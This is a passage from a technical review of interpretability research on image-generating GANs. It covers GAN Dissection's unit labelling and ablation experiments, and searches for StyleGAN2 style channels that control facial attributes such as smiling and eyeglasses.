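I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether the unit marks a pixel reduces the uncertainty about whether that pixel belongs to the class. H is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. The ratio is 1 when each fully determines the other and 0 when they are unrelated. The threshold was chosen on a separate set of images to avoid fitting it to the images used for scoring.

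Each unit was labelled with its best-matching class, and the match counted if the IoU was above 0.05 and the two areas agreed on more than 75% of pixels. An IoU of 0.05 is a low bar, because two areas of equal size reach it when just under a tenth of each overlaps. One of the best examples was a unit in a dining-room generator that matched tables of many colours and materials, seen from many viewpoints. Its IoU was 0.34, which for equal areas means that about half of each overlaps.

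### How good the labels are

Bau and colleagues compared the automatic labels with human ones for all 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator. Between five and nine people described each unit in a word or two after looking at the image patches that activated it most. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace". Of these, 154 also had an automatic label with an IoU above 0.05, and for 104 of them that label was the word people had chosen. Most of the other labels named something similar, such as "ottoman" where people had said "sofa". Another group of people rated the 154 automatic labels, and 149 labels received majority approval.

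The program may have been more accurate than the raters in the five cases they rejected. The raters saw only the 20 strongest images for each unit, while the program measured 1,000. One unit looked like a sofa unit in the top 20 images but marked mostly ceilings in the larger sample.

The existing labels are therefore fairly reliable, but for 311 of the 512 units, fewer than half the people agreed on any one description. Some of these units may respond to mixtures of things, or to patterns that are hard to describe in a word or two.

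The method can also find only concepts on its fixed list of classes, so a count of object units partly reflects the list. The remaining 47 of the 201 units had a name that people agreed on but no confident automatic label. One responded to letterboxing, the white bars along the top and bottom of some pictures, for which the segmentation network has no class. The segmentation network also makes many mistakes. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to the 2018 work, reports that the network's average IoU for objects was 23.4% on labelled photographs. The network does even worse on images unlike its training photographs. In an older GAN that drew distorted bedrooms, its mistakes gave some units the labels "sky", "ground" and "building". Those labels disappeared when Bau and colleagues left out the units most active in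 unrealistic images.

A list of units also cannot show what a generator fails to draw. In his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau (2021) compared a church generator's output with its training photographs. Many of the photographs contained people, but very few of the generated images did.

### Layers, scenes and training methods

In a living-room generator, the units in layer 1 matched almost nothing, apart from two that weakly matched the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and parts of objects, and from layer 10 on, units matched materials, edges and colours. Layers 4 to 7 work at resolutions from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32, roughly the range of StyleGAN's coarse and middle styles. *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis* (2019) reports a similar order in other GANs, with scene layout in the early layers, objects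 in the middle layers and colour schemes in the later layers.

The object units also depended on the training pictures. A kitchen generator had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and a conference-room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies. As a bedroom generator trained, more of its units came to match objects, and they matched more kinds of object.

Bau and colleagues also compared three versions of Progressive GAN. When the discriminator received statistics on how much the images in a batch varied, the number of object, part and material types with matching units rose by more than 40%. Normalising the activations at each position raised the number of matching units by a further 19%. Both changes also made the images more realistic, which fits the idea that better generators have more object units, but three versions are too few to establish a general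 rule.

### Switching units off and on

None of this shows that the units cause the objects. To test that, Bau and colleagues split the generator at a layer. The first part computes the layer's activations r, and the second part, f, turns them into an image. For a set of units U and a set of positions P, they produced two altered images:

$$x_a = f(0,\; r_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_i = f(k,\; r_{\text{rest}})$$

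In $x_a$ the chosen units are off (ablated) at those positions, and in $x_i$ they are on (inserted). Everything else in the layer, $r_{\text{rest}}$, stays as it was. The constant k holds each unit's average activation at places where the object normally appears. The average causal effect (ACE) is the difference in how much of the object the segmentation network then finds:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

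To make effects on rare and common objects comparable, they divided this difference by the object's usual share of the picture. Suppose trees normally cover 20% of the pixels, but cover 30% when a set of units is on and 8% when it is off. The difference is 22 percentage points, and dividing it by 20 gives a normalised effect of 1.1.

Finding the best set is harder than scoring one. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead gave every unit a dial $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1. At 0 the unit keeps its own value, at 1 the intervention replaces it entirely, and in between the two mix. Gradient descent then adjusted all the dials together:

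$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\big(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \|\alpha\|_2\big)$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect, the second penalises large dial settings, and λ sets the balance between them. The search starts from the IoU scores, so the unit that best matches the object begins at 1. It concentrates on positions where the object is present or could be made to appear, because most positions in a church picture provide little information about doors. Bau and colleagues then kept the 20 units with the highest settings and set the rest to 0. They chose 20 to make objects and generators comparable, so it isn't a measure of how many units an object depends on.

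One weakness is that the same segmentation network helps choose the units and then measures the effect. An intervention that smeared a tree beyond recognition would count as removing it. But the edited pictures that Bau and colleagues show look realistic, so this probably doesn't explain the main results.

### Objects that vanish and objects that shrink

In conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the pixels showing people, and different sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. These results are averages over 1,000 images, with the same units off in every image. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser with their 20 units off, but rarely disappeared.

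The result also depended on the type of room. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as the tables and chairs. Sometimes a painting or another similar-looking object replaced a window. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned no alternative to it. For example, a conference room needs chairs, and building codes require windows in bedrooms.

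That is plausible, but they did not test it against the simpler possibility that some objects depend on more than 20 units. In layer 3 of the dining-room generator, 31 units matched tables or parts of them, and in layer 4 of the living-room generator, 65 matched sofas. If chairs in conference rooms are similar, switching off 20 units would leave many others to draw them.

In the 2020 follow-up, Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units in layer 4 with the highest IoU for trees in church scenes, without searching for causal effect, and switched them off in 10,000 images. This removed 53.3% of the tree pixels and left other objects, such as buildings, unchanged. Where a tree had stood in front of a church, walls and windows appeared. Bau and colleagues argue that the generator had computed more of the building than the picture showed, which bears on whether it represents objects separately. But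 the later layers might instead have filled the gap based on its surroundings, in which case the generator had not computed the hidden wall beforehand.

### Units that cause faults

Units can control visual faults as well as objects. Progressive GAN sometimes produces badly distorted patches, and Bau and colleagues found units that were most active in images with these faults. A person looked at the ten images that most strongly activated each of 512 units, and took about ten minutes to pick out 20 units suspected of causing the distortion.

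They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to measure the effect of switching off these 20 units. The FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, as summarised by an image-recognition network, and lower is better. Removing the 20 units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the edited image to the original in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% for random units. The comparison with random units rules out the possibility that switching off any 20 units would help. However, the FID scores came from 10,000 images that strongly activated the suspect units and so were likely to be faulty, and the gain would be smaller for ordinary output. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) give different figures in *On the Units of GANs*, a short version of the same work, without explaining the change (an FID of 52.87 falling to 32.11,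 and a preference of 79.0%). The FID falls by nearly the same proportion in both.

Bau and colleagues also tried to find the faulty units automatically, by computing a separate FID for the images that most activated each unit. Ten of the 20 worst units on this measure were also among the 20 that a person had chosen. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) examined this approach on three Progressive GANs. They found that one of the worst-scoring units in a church model seemed to draw natural scenes, and that each type of fault depended on several units. The 20 worst-scoring units did not include all of those behind one texture fault, which disappeared only when the researchers switched off 15 units chosen by eye. Switching off more and more units also degraded the trees and buildings.

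Their own method trains a classifier on hand-labelled faulty images, locates the faulty regions, and looks for units whose maps overlap those regions. It then weakens a fifth of the units in each of the early layers instead of silencing a few in one layer. These are the FID scores on 1,000 faulty images per model:

| Generator | Faulty images, unedited | Automatic method of Bau and colleagues | Method of Tousi and colleagues | Images without faults |
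|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 46.95 | 40.66 | 23.96 | 22.37 |
| Bedrooms | 61.17 | 48.48 | 40.71 | 29.15 |
| Faces | 36.16 | 44.37 | 34.71 | 29.80 |

The earlier method helped with churches and bedrooms but made faces worse, and the newer one improved faces only slightly. On some faces, the newer method removed glasses or sunglasses along with the fault, which Tousi and colleagues attribute to unwanted patterns the classifier had learned. A unit can thus contribute to both a fault and good parts of the picture. On 100 faulty faces from StyleGAN2, an adapted version of the method lowered the FID only from 117.91 to 113.08.

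### Why a door won't appear in the sky

Switching on 20 door units at one position of a church scene can add a door. The activations are the same each time, but the door's size, style and orientation suit the building. The intervention works best where there is already a window, and also works on brick. It has practically no effect in the sky or on a tree. The 2020 follow-up confirmed this by testing every position in 10,000 images.

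Bau and colleagues traced how the inserted activations affected later layers. A small change in layer 4 grew through the following layers and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, the effect was larger for insertions on a building than for those near trees or sky. The later layers therefore determine whether a door appears, but *GAN Dissection* did not explain how they suppress doors.

One reason is presumably that the intervention changes only 20 of the 512 numbers at that position. The other 492 still represent sky, as do the numbers at neighbouring positions, and the next layer combines them all.

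Later work looked for rules of this kind in the weights. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, treat a layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. A key k is the list of all activations at one position, and the value v is the small pattern of activations that the layer produces around that position in response:

$$v \approx W k$$

W contains the layer's weights. Similar contexts in different pictures, such as the tops of towers, have similar keys. On this account, active door units on a wall and active door units in the sky belong to different keys, and training never required the layer to produce a door from the sky key.

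If that is right, it should be possible to change one rule without retraining the network. To assign a new value to a key $k_*$ while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible, the weights must change in a particular way:

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}$$

The matrix C records how the activations in ordinary keys vary together. Multiplying $k_*$ by the inverse of C steers the change away from patterns that many other keys share. The vector Λ sets how much each output changes. This formula is exact for a linear layer. Real layers are not linear, so the method keeps the direction $C^{-1}k_*$ and finds Λ by gradient descent.

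The closest test to the door problem used a Progressive GAN that draws kitchens. In its pictures, adding a window to a wall also adds reflections to shiny tabletops. Bau, Liu and colleagues took 15 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether they had bright windows, and searched for a change to layer 6, in a single direction, that would swap bright and dim reflections. After the change, adding windows made the tabletops darker. In a StyleGAN2 church model, a similar edit replaced domes with trees, so that treetops grew out of towers, a combination that the training photographs don't contain.

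These experiments show that a generator can draw scenes that break its usual rules after someone edits a few of its associations. They support the same explanation for the missing doors only by analogy, because the edits involved reflections and domes.

### How much a single unit does

According to the project's website, by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), unit 365 of layer 4 draws trees and unit 43 draws domes. The website also hosts GAN Paint, a program with which users add or erase objects by brushing over a picture. Each button in the program controls 20 units. The experiments support this kind of control better than they support the claims about single units, because most of the evidence of causation comes from sets of 20. The evidence for single units is mostly that their maps match objects. Bau and colleagues also say that objects tend to depend on more than one unit.

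In the kitchen generator, whether unit 314 was strongly active predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture would contain a large window. But the generator also drew many large windows when the unit was inactive, so other units must be able to draw them too. In Eastwood and Williams's terms, windows have low completeness, even if unit 314 affects nothing else.

Switching off a set of units can also leave some of the unwanted feature in place or alter other parts of the image. The StyleGAN2 church model sometimes produces text resembling stock-photo watermarks. In 1,000 of its images, Bau, Liu and colleagues counted 64 of these marks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off the 30 units most associated with the text removed all the marks in the middle but left six at the bottom. Switching off 60 units left four and began to change other parts of the images. Changing the weights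 along a single direction, which involves many units, removed every watermark with little effect on the rest of the image.

Although the effects are spread over many units, single units may still match objects better than random mixtures of units do. Bau describes a test that found this in AlexNet, a network that classifies images. Units in its fifth layer matched 72 different concepts with an IoU above 0.04. After a random rotation of the layer's activations, which preserves all the information in them, the new mixtures matched only 18. This is only indirect evidence about the units of a generator, because AlexNet is a classifier that learned from labelled images.

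## Finding the style channels for glasses and smiling in StyleGAN2

Most of the causal evidence from Progressive GAN comes from switching 20 units at a time. In StyleGAN2, Wu and colleagues looked for a single style channel that changes one property of a face while every other channel keeps its value. The face generator has 6,048 style channels that scale units, too many to inspect by hand, so they used two searches to find candidates. The region search picks out channels whose effect stays in one part of the face, such as the mouth, and doesn't need a target attribute. The example search starts from an attribute, such as smiling, and picks out channels whose values are unusual in faces that have it. Someone still has to turn each candidate up and down and look at the pictures to learn what it does.

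### Channels that affect one region

*GAN Dissection* compared where an object appears with where a unit is active, whereas the region search uses gradients. The gradient of a pixel with respect to a channel is how fast the pixel changes as the channel increases very slightly. Plotting it for every pixel shows where the channel affects the image. This is closer to causal evidence than an activation map, because a unit can be active somewhere without affecting the finished image there. But the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. It also shows where a channel acts but not what it does, so a lipstick channel and a smile channel would both have strong gradients at the mouth.

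The standard algorithm for gradients, back-propagation, gives the effect of all channels on one pixel in a single pass, so a complete set of maps takes at least one pass per pixel. Wu and colleagues therefore shrank the maps to 32 by 32, which means 1,024 cells per image instead of about a million. A segmentation network trained on labelled faces divided each image into regions such as hair, nose and clothes, and each cell took the label that covered most of it. For an image with style code s, the overlap between channel u and region c is

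$$\mathrm{OC}^s_{u,c} = \frac{\big|(G^s_u > t^s_{u,c}) \cap M^s_c\big|}{|M^s_c|^{d}}, \qquad d = 2$$

Here $G^s_u$ is the channel's gradient map, $M^s_c$ is the set of cells in the region, and the bars denote the number of cells. The threshold t is chosen to select exactly as many cells as the region contains. For a mouth of 30 cells, the formula counts how many of the 30 cells that the channel affects most are in the mouth.

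The exponent d favours small regions. For example, a channel might act mainly on the mouth, which covers 30 cells, but also slightly on the hair, which covers 300. Of the channel's 30 strongest cells, 24 lie in the mouth, and of its 300 strongest, 255 lie in the hair. With d = 1, the hair would score higher, at 0.85 to the mouth's 0.80. With d = 2, the mouth scores 24/900 = 0.027 and the hair 255/90,000 = 0.003, so the channel counts as a mouth channel. Wu and colleagues chose 2 because a large overlap between two small areas is a sign of precise localisation.

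They repeated this for 1,000 random faces and recorded the best-matching region each time. A channel counted as locally active if the same region was the best match in the majority of the images and at least twice as often as the next most common region. For example, a channel that best matched the mouth in 600 images would qualify only if no other region was the best match in more than 300.

In the face model, 1,871 of the channels that scale units passed (31%), and none of the channels in the colour layers did. According to the supplement by Wu and colleagues, 35% of the 1,871 act on clothes, 21% on hair, 10% on ears, 6% on the mouth and 1.4% on the eyes. Most of the 1,871 are in the middle layers.

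Not all of the 1,871 channels are nameable controls. Wu and colleagues looked at the most localised channels in each of nine regions and counted those they found meaningful. Their counts add up to 37 of the 45 channels in the top five of each region, 62 of the 90 in the top ten, and 103 of the 180 in the top 20. The proportion falls from 82% in the top five to 57% in the top 20, and nobody counted further down the list. Eyebrows had the most meaningful channels, with 19 out of 20, while eyes and ears had six each. The counts may also include several channels that do much the same thing, such as changing the size of the lips.

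Channels for the same region can have different effects. Some ear channels change whether the ear is visible, some change its shape, and one adds an earring.

### Channels that smiling faces have in common

The example search needs pictures that show the attribute. Wu and colleagues used the classifiers trained on CelebA to select 1,000 generated faces that scored very highly for each attribute, and looked up the style codes that had produced them. They then expressed each channel's value as its distance from the average over all generated faces, in standard deviations:

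$$\delta^e = \frac{s^e - \mu^p}{\sigma^p}, \qquad \theta_u = \frac{|\mu^e_u|}{\sigma^e_u}$$

In the first formula, $s^e$ is the style code of one example, and $\mu^p$ and $\sigma^p$ are the mean and standard deviation of the styles over the population of generated faces. In the second, $\mu^e_u$ and $\sigma^e_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of δ for channel u over the examples. The relevance score θ is high when the examples differ from the population by a similar amount in the same direction.

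Here are two invented channels and four smiling faces:

| | Population mean and standard deviation | Values in the four faces | Normalised deviations | Mean | Spread | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 10 and 2 | 12, 13, 11, 12 | 1, 1.5, 0.5, 1 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| Channel B | 0 and 5 | 20, −5, 15, 0 | 4, −1, 3, 0 | 1.5 | 2.06 | 0.7 |

Channel A ranks far higher than channel B because it is above its population mean in every smiling face. Channel B has the larger average deviation, but two of the faces account for all of it, and one of the others is below the population mean. The sign of a channel's average deviation also suggests whether to raise or lower it to add a smile.

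Because the method compares the examples with the whole population, it needs no counterexamples. This is convenient for an attribute such as blond hair, where a fair set of counterexamples would have to include every other hair colour. However, the method works poorly for very common attributes. If nearly every face lacks a beard, the average beardless face is almost the same as the average face, so no channel stands out.

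A high score also shows only that a channel correlates with an attribute. Faces with grey hair tend to have wrinkles, so a wrinkle channel can score well for grey hair without affecting hair. Wu and colleagues therefore took the 30 highest-ranked channels for each of the 26 attributes, changed them one at a time and checked all 780 results by eye.

### The table of channels

CelebA has 40 attributes, and Wu and colleagues dropped 14 before the search. Nine, such as baldness and narrow eyes, were too rare in the generated faces. They considered two others, "attractive" and "heavy make up", too subjective. They considered the remaining three, such as "mouth slightly open", either too common or too close to a midpoint between extremes.

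For 16 of the other 26, they found at least one single channel that they judged to control the attribute without changing anything else. These are the channels, written as layer/channel and listed from the earliest layer to the latest, with each one's rank for that attribute in brackets:

| Attribute | Single-channel controls |
|---|---|
| Smiling | 6/501 (1) |
| Eyeglasses | 2/97 (6), 2/175 (3), 3/120 (4), 3/288 (1) |
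| Lipstick | 15/45 (1) |
| Gender | 9/6 (1) |
| Black hair | 12/479 (1) |
| Blond hair | 12/266 (3), 12/479 (1) |
| Grey hair | 11/286 (1) |
| Wavy hair | 5/92 (3), 6/323 (28), 6/394 (7), 6/500 (1), 8/128 (2) |
| Bangs | 3/259 (1), 5/414 (3), 6/128 (4), 6/285 (2), 6/322 (9), 6/487 (11), 6/504 (14), 9/295 (8) |
| Receding hairline | 5/414 (1), 6/322 (2), 6/497 (3), 6/504 (8) |
| Sideburns | 12/237 (2) |
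| Goatee | 9/421 (1) |
| Double chin | 9/132 (1) |
| Earrings | 8/81 (1) |
| Suit or tie | 6/223 (11), 8/292 (2), 9/441 (1), 11/358 (3) |
| Hat | 5/200 (7) |

The top-ranked channel worked for 14 of the 16 attributes. The exceptions are sideburns, whose control came second, and hats, whose control came seventh.

All four eyeglasses channels are in the layers at 8 by 8 resolution. The smile channel is at 16 by 16, the hair-colour channels are at 64 by 64, and the lipstick channel is at 128 by 128. The location of the eyeglasses channels agrees with Karras and colleagues' style-swapping experiment, in which swapping the styles in the coarsest layers transferred the glasses. Glasses change the structure of the upper face, whereas lipstick only recolours a small area.

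Ten of the attributes have exactly one channel. The others have two to eight, and most of those attributes concern hair. Wu and colleagues write that the hair channels are not redundant, because each produces its own style of bangs or waves. They don't say this about the four glasses channels, and it is unclear whether those produce different kinds of glasses or contribute to the same ones.

The table has 37 entries but only 33 different channels. Channel 12/479 appears under both black and blond hair, presumably because it sets how dark the hair is. Three channels appear under both bangs and a receding hairline, which are also near-opposites. So some of the 16 CelebA attributes are opposite ends of the same scale rather than separate things the generator learned to control.

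Wu and colleagues found the channels with 1,000 examples each, then tested whether a user could find them with far fewer. They drew random sets of 10, 20 or 30 examples for smiling, grey hair and sideburns, and counted a trial as a success if the top five channels included one from the table. Accuracy was higher with more examples, and also when they considered only channels that the region search had assigned to the right part of the face. With that restriction, 20 examples gave a success rate above 92%.

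The restriction helps because a smile search only has to consider the roughly 116 channels that act on the mouth, instead of all 6,048. Five random guesses from those 116 would include the right channel about 4% of the time, still far below 92%. However, the test covers only three attributes, and each already had a known channel that ranked first or second. A user who wanted a hat, or an attribute with no single channel, could expect worse results.

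### What depended on the researchers' eyes

The searches are automatic, but the main result of 16 out of 26 depends on the researchers' judgement. Wu and colleagues decided which attributes were too ambiguous to include, which localised channels were meaningful, and whether each of the 780 candidates changed the target without changing the rest of the face. They call the counts of meaningful channels subjective. Bau and colleagues had asked outside raters to check their units, but Wu and colleagues did not do this for any of their decisions, so we can't tell how often another person would have disagreed.

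The paper lists earrings among the 16 attributes with a disentangled control, but its table of channels marks the earring control as entangled with gender. A strict count would leave 15.

The same table in the supplement has a column headed "related attributes". It lists the size of the face or eyes beside the smile channel, and gender, wrinkles and beards beside the eyeglasses channels. Wu and colleagues don't explain the column, but it probably describes what the other highly ranked channels did. If it listed side effects of the chosen channels, it would contradict the claim that they are disentangled. Greying men with wrinkles and beards often wear glasses, so channels for those features would rank highly for glasses too. The four glasses channels also share a single entry, which fits this reading, and the note about earrings and gender would hardly be necessary if this column already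 recorded side effects. The entry for hats is "nothing change", which would make sense if the six channels that ranked above the hat control had no visible effect.

The column is therefore weak evidence that the smile channel enlarges the face or changes the eyes, and no evidence that it leaves them unchanged. Only measurements of the edited pictures can show whether the channel affects them.

### Attributes without a channel

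The search found no clean single-channel control for ten attributes: young, chubby, high cheekbones, bags under the eyes, big nose, big lips, brown hair, straight hair, arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows. Wu and colleagues attribute most of these failures to correlations in the photographs. High cheekbones are correlated with smiling, big lips with skin colour, and bags under the eyes with eye size.

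"Young" and "high cheekbones" may pose different problems. "Young" summarizes many visible signs, so a single channel for it would be surprising however good the search was. Cheekbones are a specific part of the face, so a channel for them might exist. But CelebA's labellers, and hence the classifier, may have marked high cheekbones mainly on smiling faces, because a smile lifts the cheeks. The examples would then be mostly smiling people, and the search would return the smile channel.

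The example search can miss channels that exist. It did not identify channel 9/30, which arches the eyebrows, or 12/325, which makes them bushier, though the region search had found both. Wu and colleagues count these misses as failures of the example search. Including these two channels, at least 18 of the 26 attributes have a single-channel control. Nobody has found one in this way for the other eight, but one may still exist.

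### Ranking channels by a classifier's response

Yan, Zhao and Shen (2023), in *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels*, searched the same space by asking which channels would most change a classifier's score. They generate a face I, run an attribute classifier F on it, and trace the gradient back through the classifier and the generator to the styles:

$$\frac{\partial F(I)}{\partial s} = \frac{\partial F(I)}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial s}$$

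They average this over 20 to 50 faces that have the attribute and rank the channels by the result. Averaging matters because a single face reveals only some of the relevant channels. For example, a face with black hair led them to a channel for black hair but not to one for red hair. The classifier's output is one number, so each face needs one backward pass instead of one per pixel.

Their results support the table above. The top channels for smiling, lipstick, goatees and gender are again 6/501, 15/45, 9/421 and 9/6. For eyeglasses, they list 3/228 first, which looks like a misprint for 3/288, along with 3/120 and 2/175. Channels are numbered arbitrarily, and the numbers would differ in a separately trained generator, so both groups must have studied the same network. The agreement shows that these channels are not a product of one ranking formula, but it doesn't show whether another training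 run would produce similar ones. Both groups also relied on classifiers trained on CelebA.

The other entries show how ranking channels with a classifier can go wrong. The smile channel also comes first for "big nose", perhaps because smiling widens the nose. Two of the channels listed for smiling, 6/113 and 6/378, are the top two for "chubby". The list for goatees includes 9/6 and 12/237, which Wu and colleagues' table gives as controls for gender and sideburns. Making a face more masculine raises a goatee classifier's score, but few people would call a channel that does this a goatee control.

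Yan and colleagues also report a channel for "young" that the earlier searches missed. They say it controls wrinkles, but Wu and colleagues had already found a wrinkle channel. Both groups agree that one channel can't control all the features that make a face look young, such as hair and eyebrows.

*Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* also claims that StyleSpace fails to find a disentangled channel for eyeglasses, because its edit changed the other attributes more than the glasses. This claim is harder to accept, since at least two of the paper's own eyeglasses channels are in Wu and colleagues' table. For smiling, both methods rank channel 6/501 first, but the paper gives the two edits very different scores (smiling changed 2.5 times as much as the other attributes did on average for one edit, and 8.4 times as much for the other). If both edits used that channel,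 the gap must come from how the edits were made or measured, not from the quality of the search.

The gradients also indicate roughly how concentrated control is. For the mouth region, the 200 strongest of the 9,088 style channels (about 2%) account for 40.6% of the total gradient. The rest is spread thinly over the other channels, so many channels affect the mouth slightly, but only a few have an effect that a person would notice.

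### Searching with words

The example search and the classifier search only work for attributes that someone has examples of or a trained classifier for. Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *StyleCLIP*, removed this limit with CLIP, a pair of networks that convert pictures and text into vectors in a shared space. CLIP is trained to make a picture's vector more similar to the vector of a fitting description than to the vectors of other descriptions. Patashnik and colleagues propose several ways of editing pictures with CLIP, one of which scores every style channel.

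The first step turns words into a direction. *StyleCLIP* converts a description of the target, such as "a sports car", and a neutral description, such as "a car", into vectors and subtracts the neutral vector from the target vector. For glasses, *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023), which reuses the method, subtracts "a face" from "a face with Eyeglasses". Single sentences give noisy vectors, so *StyleCLIP* averages the vectors from 80 templates, such as "a cropped photo of the" followed by the description. The difference between the averaged vectors, scaled to length one, is Δt.

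The second step measures what each channel does. For channel c, the program takes 100 random style codes and generates two pictures from each, one with the channel five standard deviations higher and one with it five lower. The difference between the CLIP vectors of the two pictures is $\Delta i_c$. The relevance of the channel is the average projection of this difference onto the target direction:

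$$R_c = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\Delta i_c \cdot \Delta t\big]$$

This assumes that a change in a picture and the matching change in its description point in roughly the same direction. Finally, the edit changes each channel by a step equal to its relevance, skipping channels whose relevance is below a threshold β in absolute value.

The second step needs more than a million pictures for a face model, but it only has to be done once. The average vector for each channel can then be reused for any description, so testing a new attribute takes one multiplication of vectors per channel. The method changes each channel and observes the effect, whereas the example search looks for channels that are high in faces with the attribute. However, the method relies on CLIP to measure the effect, and changing a channel by five standard deviations may take some faces outside the range where CLIP's vectors are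 reliable.

The threshold β controls how many channels an edit changes. With the description "grey hair" and a high β, only the colour of the hair changes. Lowering β also adds wrinkles and changes the shape of the face, because CLIP's direction for grey hair is partly a direction for old age. For real photographs of faces, Patashnik and colleagues start with β set so that 20 channels are active. Their edits therefore usually change a small set of channels together, although each channel is scored by changing it alone.

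Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Input-Agnostic Manipulation Directions in StyleGAN with Text Guidance* that scoring channels separately misses edits that appear only when several channels move together. For example, GANSpace, which finds without labels the main ways in which a generator's codes vary, has a direction that gives a man a wide smile. StyleCLIP could not reproduce this edit with descriptions such as "smiling man" or "grinning man". Kim and colleagues therefore convert many such directions into CLIP vectors and fit the channel scores to reproduce the directions, so that each channel's score reflects the channels that usually move with it. Some interaction between channels is to be expected, given StyleGAN2's rescaling step.

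*StyleMC* (Kocasarı, Dirik and colleagues, 2021) directly compares editing one channel with editing many. The method uses gradient descent on 128 random faces to find a combination of channels, which takes about five seconds. One term of the objective rewards pictures that CLIP matches to the description, and another penalises changes in identity, as judged by a face-recognition network. When the search was limited to one channel, it succeeded for "blonde" but failed for "mohawk", and the edit added unrelated features such as eyeglasses. A mohawk needs short sides and a tall strip in the middle, and this generator apparently has no single channel that produces both.

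### Groups of channels

If several channels affect the same feature, it may be more natural to look for groups from the start. Simsar, Kocasari and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them*, do this without labels or descriptions. They turn each channel up and down in 128 pictures, record which parts of each picture change, and cluster channels with similar patterns of change. A second program then selects a varied set of channels, with a smaller reward for each further channel from a cluster it has already used. They describe the style channels as partly redundant, since hundreds of them affect hair. This doesn't quite contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that each hair channel makes its own hairstyle, because the clusters group channels mainly by where they act, and two channels can change the same hair in different ways.

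Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Style Intervention*, assumed that most visual features depend on several units jointly, the opposite of the assumption behind a single-channel search. They trained a linear classifier to recognise each attribute from the 9,088 style channels, with a penalty that drove 97% of the weights to zero for eyeglasses and 96% for smiling. This left about 280 channels in use for eyeglasses and about 360 for smiling, compared with four and one in Wu and colleagues' table. The two results are compatible because the classifier can use any channel that tends to be high when a face has glasses, including those for age and gender, even if changing that channel would not add glasses to a face.

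A channel can control the right attribute, but only incompletely. In *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) noticed that a single goatee channel produced a patchy goatee. They traced this to the unit's map, which was active over only part of the area where a full goatee would grow. A style channel scales its unit, so it has little effect where the unit is inactive.

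To fix this, they first measure how strongly each channel affects each region over 10,000 faces. They assign a channel to a region if that region receives more than a set share of the channel's total effect, between 10% and 20%. They then take a rough direction for the attribute, which can be as simple as the difference between one face with raised eyebrows and one without, and set it to zero for every channel outside the region's group. They also adjust the styles of the preceding layer so that the chosen units become active across the whole region and inactive elsewhere.

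They compared this with the top single channel from StyleSpace on 3,000 faces. An edit succeeded if it could raise the classifier's score by one standard deviation while the face still looked realistic. Region purity is the share of the total squared change in pixels that falls inside the target region:

| Attribute | Success, single channel | Success, group | Region purity, single channel | Region purity, group |
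|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | 78% | 97% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Bushy eyebrows | 84% | 93% | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Black hair | 58% | 84% | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The single channels worked on most faces but were often too weak, especially for black hair. The comparison is somewhat unfair for bangs, since Wu and colleagues list eight channels for different styles of bangs and this test used only one.

The purity scores are evidence about whether single channels act locally. For bushy eyebrows, 69% of the squared change lay outside the eyebrows. The measure may explain part of this, because eyebrows are small and a bushier eyebrow has to cover some of the skin around it. Slight changes over the rest of a large image can also add up without being visible. The region search would not detect such changes, because it covers only the area where a channel's effect is strongest.

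## Single channels compared with directions across many channels

A group of style channels can produce fuller bangs and bushier eyebrows than one channel can. A direction may change all 9,088 style channels at once. Researchers edited faces with directions before anyone searched for single channels, and three methods became the usual points of comparison. InterFaceGAN fits its directions to labelled faces, while GANSpace and SeFa find theirs without labels. Wu and colleagues tested their channels against InterFaceGAN and GANSpace, and the channels did better. How much that result supports depends on where the directions come from.

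### Fitting a boundary to labelled faces

Yujun Shen, Bolei Zhou and collaborators developed InterFaceGAN in 2019 and 2020. To find a direction for glasses, the method generates many faces and uses a classifier to label each one as with or without glasses. It then separates the codes of the two groups with a linear support vector machine, as the separability measure does. The direction is the unit vector n perpendicular to the boundary, and replacing a face's code w with w + αn moves the face towards the side with glasses. According to Wu and colleagues, each direction requires more than 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative examples.

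Faces with glasses are older on average, so the boundary for glasses tends to tilt towards the one for age, and the edit ages the face. InterFaceGAN corrects for this by subtracting the part that the two directions share:

$$n'_{\text{glasses}} = n_{\text{glasses}} - (n_{\text{glasses}}^{\mathsf T}\, n_{\text{age}})\, n_{\text{age}}$$

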